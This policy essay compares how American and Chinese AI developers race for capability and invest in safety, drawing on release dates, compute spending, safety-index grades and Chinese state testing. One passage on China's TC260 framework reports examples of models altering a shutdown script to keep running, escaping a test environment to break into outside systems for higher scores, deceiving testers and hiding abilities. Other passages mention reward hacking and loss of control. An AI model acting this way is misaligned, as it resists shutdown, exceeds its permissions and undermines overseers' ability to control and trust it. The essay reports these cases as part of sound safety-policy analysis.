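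Some AI failures, such as the chatbot errors in Tsoy's model, resemble the car crash because customers notice them and know whom to blame. Others are more like melamine. Someone who uses a downloaded model to plan a cyberattack, for example, may leave no trace of which model it was. The worst failures, such as a model escaping human control or helping to create a pandemic, might do unlimited damage. Companies would then be unable to fix the problem in a second version, and regulators might have no chance to write new rules, so both would have to act before the first accident.

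Customers may also want leniency from AI, as drivers do from vehicle inspectors. If one model refuses a request, the user can switch to another within seconds. Often the refusal was unnecessary, but switching also rewards developers that drop restrictions protecting other people. New companies with few customers have the most to gain from this, as new inspection stations did in New York. China's steady flow of new entrants makes it more exposed to this problem than America.

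The same pressure could affect outside testers of AI models. If developers can choose their tester, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. In California, government inspectors rejected cars at more than twice the rate of private stations, according to earlier research cited by Barahona and colleagues. They suggest giving each area to a single inspection company, or assigning every driver to a station and taxing those who switch. A government could similarly assign a tester to each AI developer, however many developers it oversees.

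## Are Chinese developers racing as hard as American ones?

Chinese and American AI companies compete to build the most capable model, to win users by charging less, and to get AI into as many factories, offices and products as possible. A company can compete hard on one of these and less hard on another. Only the competition over capability creates new dangerous abilities, though hurried deployment puts existing models in places where their mistakes do more harm.

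Each kind of race also has different signs. A company racing for capability puts whatever computing power it can spare into research and training, and brings a release forward or drops a test because a rival is close. In a price race, companies match one another's cuts within days, as Chinese developers have done since 2024. A race to deploy is harder to recognise, because fast adoption may just mean the product is useful. A stronger sign would be officials or managers rewarding the number of systems in use while paying little attention to how well they work.

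### Release dates

Individual companies in the two countries release models at about the same pace. The dates below are in 2026 unless marked and come from Raschka, Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) and Epoch AI.

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Fable 5.2 (by 3 December) |
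| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025), GPT-5.6 (by mid-July) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (16 July), Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (February), GLM-5.2 (June), GLM-5.3 (August) |

Anthropic took 84 days to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Moonshot took 111 days between its two models, and Z.ai about two months between its last two.

Because China has more developers, each one sees new models from domestic rivals more often. Three days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, and Tunguz (2026), an investor, expected the full version of DeepSeek V4 in the same month. A year earlier, according to Advisor Perspectives' *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*, Alibaba had updated Qwen within about a week of the release of Moonshot's Kimi K2, making it better at the coding tasks that had made K2 popular. This comes close to showing that a rival changed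 Alibaba's schedule. But nobody trains a large model from scratch in a week, so Alibaba had probably done most of the work already and only chose when to release the update.

Release dates are a weak measure of racing, because a company can give a minor update a new version number or finish a model months before releasing it.

### Distance from the frontier

Raschka measures the lag by counting the days from when a public closed model first matched or beat a model's score to when that model's weights were published. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, that puts models from different years on one scale. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next release, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December, when Fable 5.2 led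 with a score of 368 against Kimi's 337.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026.

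The trend depends on the test used. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a line through the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on that date. The title was partly a joke. When Dborin repeated the exercise for 18 tests, the average lag stayed almost constant at just under five months, and the gap still remained on 3 December.

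Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were secret.

A constant lag means that Chinese developers have improved their models about as fast as American developers have. They could have done so with less effort, because a follower knows which ideas worked and can train on a leader's outputs.

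### Money and chips

The largest difference is in computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more.

The big American internet companies also plan to spend far more than their Chinese counterparts. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's annual figure. The comparison is rough because some of that money pays for cloud services that have little to do with frontier models.

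How a company divides its compute is better evidence of its aims than how much it uses in total. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax and Zhipu, like the leading American companies, use much more compute on experiments than on the final training of the models they release. A company that only wanted to copy a recent leading model and sell it cheaply would need fewer experiments, so these two seem to be competing on capability, though on a small budget.

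Chinese developers are still short of chips, but they have adapted. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where engineers put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies use through partners abroad, and adapting a model to domestic chips takes up engineers' time. Graylin calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis".

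### Prices and deployment

Chinese companies compete on price at least as hard as American ones. In August 2026, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) found that Zhipu charged $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of text a model produces) for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charged $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.

The Chinese state pushes hardest on deployment. According to Chan, robots and other "embodied AI" are a priority in the current five-year plan and a main target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. Local officials' superiors care about social stability as well as growth, according to Graylin and colleagues, but their other criteria give officials little reason to worry about a system that works badly. The United States has no comparable system of targets, but its companies are also hurrying, and Chan considers Waymo and Tesla the world leaders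 in self-driving cars.

### Does China want to win the capability race?

Specialists disagree. Many think that China wants economic growth and wide use of AI, and that its companies are therefore not racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human expert). According to Chan, the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to strengthen many industries. Official documents mostly fit this view. The AI+ initiative and the State Council's August 2025 targets are about the use of AI. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, asks whether the leading powers can "learn to compete and cooperate" without lasting confrontation. Donald Trump, by contrast, said in July 2025 that America started the AI race and "is going to win it".

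Official language is not very reliable evidence, because a government that is behind has good reasons to deny that it is racing. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries, but that AI is now by far the technology the leadership cares about most.

The other view is that the leading Chinese laboratories want AGI, say so openly, and are behind mainly because they lack chips. The best evidence is a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. 李 and 温 checked the transcript with a firm that had invested in DeepSeek for *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026). *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives a full version, but warns that neither Liang nor the company has confirmed it and that individual figures may be wrong because speech-recognition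 and AI software produced the text.

According to the transcript, DeepSeek works only on "the main line of AGI", and its products are by-products of that work. Liang described a sequence that began with models that reason and has now reached agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Next would come models that keep learning after training, then models that develop their own successors, and finally robots. In the version of his remarks published by elsewhere, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), each new model is meant first to help DeepSeek's own developers, because this is "the fastest way to achieve AGI".

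Liang also said how far behind the company was. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) lists computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, a twentieth of what the Americans had, and a lag of 12 to 18 months. If those chips are roughly as powerful as an H100, the ratio understates DeepSeek's disadvantage. By Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had 30 times as much computing power and OpenAI 85 times, though both use much of it to serve customers. Liang's lag estimate is much longer than outsiders' estimates, perhaps because he was thinking of models that American companies had not yet released, or of abilities that the tests miss.

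Other Chinese companies have similar ambitions. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, whom Thompson also interviewed, says that Moonshot names AGI as a goal and that other companies have discussed recursive self-improvement (AI developing better AI) on calls with investors. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". According to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie considers self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warns that it would make human oversight harder.

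The two views differ partly because the first fits the government and the second fits the leading laboratories. But the government and the laboratories are becoming harder to separate. Graylin and colleagues report that the state now owns part of DeepSeek, and Epoch AI sees signs in the latest five-year plan that Beijing is becoming more interested in AGI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published a warning that AI might threaten human survival after an "intelligence explosion". It did not call for a slowdown, but officials who print such a warning are at least considering the danger.

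Chinese and American developers can also mean different things by AGI. Graylin and colleagues write that Chinese laboratories generally define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one of several long-term goals. jacquesthibs has the impression that the laboratories take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Zilan Qian, whose essay Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect gradual progress through contact with the physical world, while many Americans imagine a sudden explosion in software.

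A developer that expects the first self-improving AI to give its owner a permanent lead has far more reason to hurry than one that expects many companies to build such AI over a decade. Liang seems closer to the second position. In the transcript, he describes a "gradual singularity" and predicts that history will discard anyone who tries to keep the profits of AI for themselves. DeepSeek's staff reportedly work little overtime and choose their own projects for about half their time, which is hard to imagine at a company that believes a few weeks could decide the race.

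Even so, Liang wants to cut the American lead to six or even three months, according to 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), which also reports that he ranks timing second only to cost among the things that will decide the competition. A company with that aim will speed up when American developers do.

### What would plentiful chips change?

The chip shortage could end if Washington lifted its export controls or Chinese factories learned to make far better chips. Chinese companies would then use most of the new chips to serve customers and industry if they mainly wanted AI to be widely used, but would train much larger models if they had been racing to build more capable AI and lacked the chips.

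For the leading laboratories, the second outcome looks more likely. Liang said that only a lack of chips keeps DeepSeek from training larger models, which would certainly be better. He also told investors that further price cuts would hardly increase demand, since everybody could already afford the service. If so, DeepSeek would have little use for many more chips except in research and training. Other companies also build larger models when they can. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Companies also rent Blackwell chips abroad, and they would be unlikely to take that trouble if they did not care about the frontier.

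Money would soon be the next limit. Liang estimated that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs. Epoch AI expects the leading American developers to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. No company of DeepSeek's size could pay for one, even if Nvidia were free to sell it any chip. Chinese customers pay little for chatbots and other text services, so Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on sales abroad. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-run position of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

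Alibaba and ByteDance could probably afford to join a larger race, but Moonshot and Zhipu would need money from much richer investors or the state. Plentiful chips might therefore leave China with fewer serious contenders, each racing harder. The field is already narrowing. Graylin and colleagues counted far fewer models at the Shanghai conference than the previous year's hundred or more, and Liang expects more companies to stop building their own models.

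Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's most advanced chips until October 2022, but this access did not start a race to AGI. They used AI mostly for specific tasks and, as Singer and Sheehan describe, dominated the world market for facial recognition. ChatGPT took them by surprise that November, and companies and officials changed their aims just as chips became scarce.

The chip shortage probably explains more of China's restraint than the number of its companies does. Those companies are asking for the means to speed up, so having many of them shouldn't get the credit for a calmer race for capability. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that the gap with American companies will narrow much within two or three years. The gap could widen if American companies use their larger stock of chips to run AI systems that speed up their research.

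### Chinese models and American prices

Liu attributes two pricing decisions by American companies to Chinese companies catching up. In August 2026 OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for its GPT-5.6 Luna model and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic dropped a plan to raise the price of Sonnet 5. Liu's examples include an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who moved some work from Anthropic's coding tool to GLM-5.2 and found the two equally good for about 70% of everyday tasks.

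American companies had good reason to cut prices, because customers were switching to Chinese models that cost less than half as much. The cuts Liu reports also do not include GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Moonshot chose to compare with Kimi K3. American companies seem to have accepted lower margins on work that a Chinese model could do, but not where they were still ahead. Chinese competition was probably not the only cause of the cuts, since models are getting cheaper to run, and OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other and with Google.

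### Less to win, or less time?

Close followers could slow the leaders down or speed them up. If a rival will soon sell something nearly as good at a much lower price, leading is worth less, and the leaders have less reason to take risks for it. But a leader that is only three months ahead will lose its lead if it spends four more months on testing.

The evidence on whether leading has become less valuable is mixed. By September 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, at 60% of the price. Chinese models also accounted for eight of the ten most used on OpenRouter in August. Yet customers spent more on American models, and Chinese ones took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task. Followers have mostly taken the cheaper part of the market.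 Investors gave OpenAI and Anthropic record sums in the first half of 2026, which suggests they still expected leading to be enormously valuable.

The evidence about time is mainly what people say. Thompson often hears that America cannot slow down because China won't. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei never explains how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Trump said after meeting Xi in September that he still intended to outpace China.

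Some of those who warn about China have also profited from doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology companies Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese progress while pressing for more military spending on AI, and both won lucrative defence contracts. American developers have also weakened their promises to pause dangerous work. But none of this shows that an American company released a model early or cut a test short because of a Chinese model.

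Chinese followers are also rarely a leader's closest rivals. On Mozilla's September list, closed models held the first four places and open ones the next four. If Anthropic delayed a model by two months, it would have to worry about OpenAI and Google before Moonshot. China matters more to whether all the American companies could slow down together.

### Few champions, but no calm

Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* introduces the contest between the two countries by remarking that everyone is watching the one between OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the clearest evidence of racing comes from the champions' own leaders. Lee reports that in September 2026 several of them renewed their calls to slow frontier development, and that Amodei proposed a coordinated approach. Executives who want rivals bound to a slower pace are probably going faster than they would like. These leaders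 may have had other motives, such as protecting their lead or their reputations, but they kept releasing models every few months while saying the industry should slow down.

This counts heavily against the idea that concentration alone makes companies race less. A handful of companies lead American AI development, and they appear to race harder for capability than the more numerous Chinese developers do. This is consistent with Gan's and Polborn's models, both of which allow for an intense race between only two or three rivals. But having more American companies wouldn't necessarily make them race less. The American champions also have far more chips and money than the Chinese developers, and many of their leaders expect AI to become much more powerful within a few years. Any of these factors could make them hurry, however many competitors they had.

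## Which arrangement invests more in safety?

The American developers that seem to race hardest for capability also publish the most evidence of safety work. A rich company can pay for both a huge training run and a large safety team. Companies in both countries keep most of their safety spending figures private, so outsiders have to judge from what developers publish and how their models behave in tests.

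Even with complete budgets, the answer could depend on whether we compare the share spent on safety or the total amount. Anthropic's compute budget in 2025 was so much larger than those of MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) that if Anthropic had spent 1% of its budget on safety and the two Chinese companies 10% of theirs, Anthropic would still have spent more than both combined.

### Nine companies, graded

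The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) down to F (0), using fixed standards rather than ranking the companies against each other. A company's score is its average over the six areas.

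| Company | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| SpaceXAI (graded as xAI) | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. The American scores span 2.01 points, nearly twice that gap, and SpaceXAI scored lower than two of the three Chinese companies. The difference between the countries is still probably not due to chance, because only two of the 56 possible groups of three from these eight companies have a lower average than the Chinese three.

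Most of the American advantage comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which average 2.32. Meta and SpaceXAI average 0.99, only a quarter of a point more than the Chinese firms. A few-champion arrangement evidently allows a company to take safety fairly seriously, but it doesn't make every champion do so. Even the best score corresponds to only a C+, and no company earned more than a D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

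### What the index rewards

The gap varies widely between the six areas. The table converts the published letter grades back into points and averages them. These averages are rough because each letter covers a range of scores and every F counts as zero.

| Area | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
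| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |

The two groups score almost the same on current harms, the area that depends most on how the companies' products behave. It includes the models' results on four sets of safety tests, along with privacy, watermarking, military use and the companies' response to serious incidents. Alibaba's test results were stronger than the reviewers had expected. The gap is widest in risk assessment, where a company earns points by looking for dangerous capabilities before release, letting outsiders test the model, and publishing the findings.

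The near-tie doesn't show that Chinese models are as safe as American ones. American companies lost points partly because of lawsuits over users' suicides, and Meta lost points because of a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. American courts and newspapers are much more likely to expose such harms than Chinese ones. DeepSeek also did badly on the safety tests themselves.

In the other areas, scores depend mainly on disclosure. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing measure whether a company has reported to a G7 scheme, signed a European Union code, kept promises made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, answered the institute's questionnaire, or endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. China is not in the G7, and a company with few European customers has little reason to sign a European code. A Chinese developer that ran thorough tests and reported the results only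 to its regulator would score badly.

The Future of Life Institute knows about this problem. It gave the reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area, and one of the seven reviewers, Zeng Yi, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute also concedes that it is hard to tell whether a company has weak safety practices or just discloses little about them, and that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because their regulators expect different things of them.

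Publishing in English cannot explain most of the gap, because Mistral and SpaceXAI publish in English and still scored below Zhipu and Alibaba. Zhipu, unlike Mistral and SpaceXAI, also answered the questionnaire. Disclosure has some value of its own, since outsiders cannot find mistakes in tests they don't know about. The index is therefore decent evidence that the leading American companies expose more of their safety work to criticism, but weaker evidence of how much safety work companies do in private.

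### Testing the models directly

Testing the finished models avoids some of these problems, because the tester does not need the company to publish anything. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, runs the same tests on models from both countries. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction. For each, Concordia calculates a risk index that rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls with the strength of its safeguards.

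*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports results from an earlier round of *Frontier AI risk monitoring*. Over a year, the highest risk index of any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models had early spikes, followed by declines in cyber risk.

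This is stronger evidence for the American leaders than their published documents are. GPT and Claude were among the most capable models in the world, so they could have a low index only if their safeguards were good. The later falls among the Chinese models suggest that their developers can also improve safeguards fairly quickly when they try.

Progress since then has been uneven. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes in the tests, because Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July.

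The Chinese state also tests models, mainly through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In July 2025 it published safety results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), it rated them as follows:

| CAICT's rating | Models |
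|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a finding by CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Eleven of the 15 models tested posed at least a medium risk. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to trick it.

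CAICT, a government body, published these unflattering results about its own country's leading companies. But it usually withholds the models' names, so customers cannot avoid the worst ones and their developers suffer no embarrassment. Companies also choose whether to register for its regular test rounds, where they can earn certificates.

In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its list of planned tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that the test rounds announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. In early results for the year, CAICT found that AI agents running on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful text but often failed to refuse malicious tasks.

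### Safety as compliance

Those agents did better in the areas Chinese regulators have checked the longest. The pre-launch registration review mostly covers the content a model produces. A national standard explains how to carry out the required security assessment. It is legally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its binding duties, so companies have little choice but to follow it. Penalties for breaking the binding rules run up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or revoke its licence.

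Chinese companies spend money on safety by filtering training data, employing reviewers and testing how models respond to politically sensitive questions. Some of these techniques also help stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon, but they do much less to reveal whether a model would deceive its developers or break into a computer system while carrying out an ordinary task.

Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. People close to the regulators told Graylin that officials understand "safety" mainly as security and control of information. Developers already find the rules burdensome, so they are unlikely to volunteer for more. One of the index's reviewers says Zhipu and its Chinese peers show "complete passivity" by leaving the most extreme dangers to government guidance.

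The Future of Life Institute says that, as of June 2026, China had no binding national rule that explicitly covered frontier risks or specified how companies should assess them. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

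The government has begun to address these risks through guidance. TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards, works under the country's internet regulator. It has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second version was not binding but could preview later standards and perhaps regulations. In March 2026 TC260 created a working group on AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that builds and tests large models.

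The third version followed on 14 September, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about AI that acts against its users' wishes. It warns that models may acquire system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. Its examples include a model that altered a shutdown script to keep working, and models that escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also considers whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

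The framework calls for legal, monitoring and emergency systems that keep AI under human control, but it names the promotion of innovation as the first priority. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told China Central Television that the framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark (interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). Regulators gave the earlier standard on security assessments its force in this way, so the framework could matter a good deal if they start asking for the tests it describes.

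Chinese officials can act quickly once they consider a danger urgent. When OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents operate a user's computer, became popular in China in early 2026, the industry ministry warned of its security flaws on 5 February. Within about two months, the national cybersecurity response team and the Ministry of State Security had issued guidance, and the standards committee TC260 had drafted instructions for installing and using it safely. They moved quickly partly because OpenClaw could leak data and spread misinformation, which Chinese authorities already worried about. The government has had less practice dealing with loss of control over AI. According to Concordia AI, CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked that risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

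### Signed commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance close to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research into frontier risks.

They kept some of these promises better than others. The index's reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba some credit for dedicated safety teams, and praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency to act against instructions. The record on transparency is much worse. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of them. The figure is low partly because many of the releases came before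 the commitments and some were presumably small models or minor updates. But 18 months after signing, none of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a safety framework, a document setting out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu joined American, European and other Asian companies in pledging to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Zhipu and Mistral both missed that deadline.

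Such frameworks became more common elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with one had more than doubled that year, to at least 12. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None is from mainland China. Nine are American, counting Google DeepMind, and the others are Cohere (Canada), Naver (South Korea) and G42 (United Arab Emirates).

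Chinese companies have continued to sign commitments. In February 2026, 13 of them promised to make AI agents safer, according to Concordia AI. Signing a commitment takes little effort, and a reviewer for the index called the commitments "generic". They would be more useful if the alliance published what each company had done.

### A busier autumn

Several Chinese companies did more in the second half of 2026, after the index's cutoff for evidence. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, with independent tests of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

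According to the October issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, ByteDance had a new safety department, and DeepSeek was taking measures against reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

The existence of a new department doesn't show whether it is a serious research group or a new name for the people who handle registration. Tencent's document and DeepSeek's outside assessment are better evidence, because they go beyond anything registration requires. They also make the 0.74 average out of date, though it is unclear by how much. DeepSeek had received an F for risk assessment, and one commissioned study would not bring it level with companies that have tested for dangerous capabilities over several generations of models.

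### Can Chinese companies afford it?

Having many companies could reduce safety investment by leaving each one with too little money. Much safety work costs roughly the same however many customers a company has. Every developer needs secure computers, specialists in biology and cybersecurity, and people who can build new tests when a model becomes too capable for the old ones.

Suppose a thorough safety programme costs $50 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of that revenue on it. For DeepSeek, the programme would equal 5% of total costs, which its founder estimates at about $1 billion a year. If ten developers each ran such a programme, they would spend $500 million a year, much of it on building the same tests. Price wars squeeze margins, which makes these programmes harder to fund.

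Yet the scores do not follow wealth very closely. Alibaba scored 0.01 points less than Zhipu, a far smaller company. Meta, one of the most profitable companies in the world, scored half as much as Anthropic, and SpaceXAI, which has a rich parent company, scored lower still. Some of the missing items are cheap. A few people could write a safety framework or a whistleblower protection policy within weeks, although carrying it out would cost more. Lack of money may keep a start-up from matching Anthropic's testing, but it does not explain why Alibaba had published no framework.

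Many companies could also share the fixed cost if the government or an industry body built one set of difficult tests and ran them on every company's models. China has the beginnings of such a system. Graylin and colleagues describe a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory does much of the technical work. Its OpenCompass system covers hundreds of tests. The laboratory also trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

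The laboratory would need more independence and more power to do this properly. It develops models that compete with the ones it might judge, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's unreleased model or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. Shared testing also has a weakness, because companies that all rely on the same tests will miss the same dangers.

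### Chips, lag and law

A shortage of advanced chips probably limits how much testing Chinese developers can do, but they could have done more with the chips they had. SpaceXAI has far more computing power than DeepSeek and scored only slightly higher. DeepSeek and Tencent arranged their outside assessments in 2026, while Chinese companies still had trouble getting advanced chips. Several of the people Graylin met in Shanghai blamed American export controls, arguing that a laboratory with too few chips will cut corners on testing, so a government that cared about safety would sell it more. The argument is plausible, because testing uses many of the same chips that a company needs for training and customers, but it also serves people who want the controls lifted.

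Distance from the frontier fits the scores better. The three companies with the best claim to lead have the three highest scores, ahead of Meta, SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies and Mistral. A follower can reason that if the leader's model caused no disaster, a slightly weaker one probably won't either. Its own models may also lack the capabilities that the most demanding tests look for.

If that were the main reason, Chinese companies should test more as their models become more dangerous. The events of 2026 seem to fit this. Moonshot restricted the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 had been. The staged release of GLM-5.3 came soon after Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. But at the time, officials were also paying more attention to loss of control, and Chinese and American leaders were discussing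 AI risks, so the companies may have been responding to politics.

Distance from the frontier does not fully explain which companies invest in safety. Cohere, Naver and G42 are further from it than Alibaba, but all three have safety frameworks. The American leaders also have different origins from other companies. OpenAI and DeepMind began with the stated aim of building human-level AI safely, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. These companies might have invested in safety however many rivals they had.

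Regulation explains more of the pattern, especially why scores differ between areas of the index. Chinese law punishes companies for their models' output, and Chinese companies score close to American ones on current harms. The law did not require them to publish tests for frontier risks, and they rarely did. In the United States, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. American companies can therefore treat safety as a matter of compliance too. SpaceXAI scored higher for its framework than for most other areas, but the reviewers found nothing in it that would force the company to hold back a dangerous model.

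The California law applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to spare small companies the expense. This works tolerably well when a few large companies build nearly all the most capable models. It would leave larger gaps in an industry with many firms, because a start-up could train a model close to the frontier while earning less than the threshold. A Chinese law would have to base its threshold on a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it, rather than on revenue. Thorbecke reports that officials have announced plans for legislation covering AI's entire life cycle, which could set such a threshold.

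None of this evidence shows a large effect from the number of companies alone. Having many rivals makes safety teams harder to afford, especially for start-ups such as Moonshot and Zhipu. But a rule requiring dangerous-capability tests would probably change how Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance behave more than a merger of some smaller competitors would.

### Weaker promises to pause

The leading American companies have meanwhile become less willing to pause development. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Keeping such a promise can hurt a company's business more than any other part of a safety framework, because a company that pauses may lose its place in the market.

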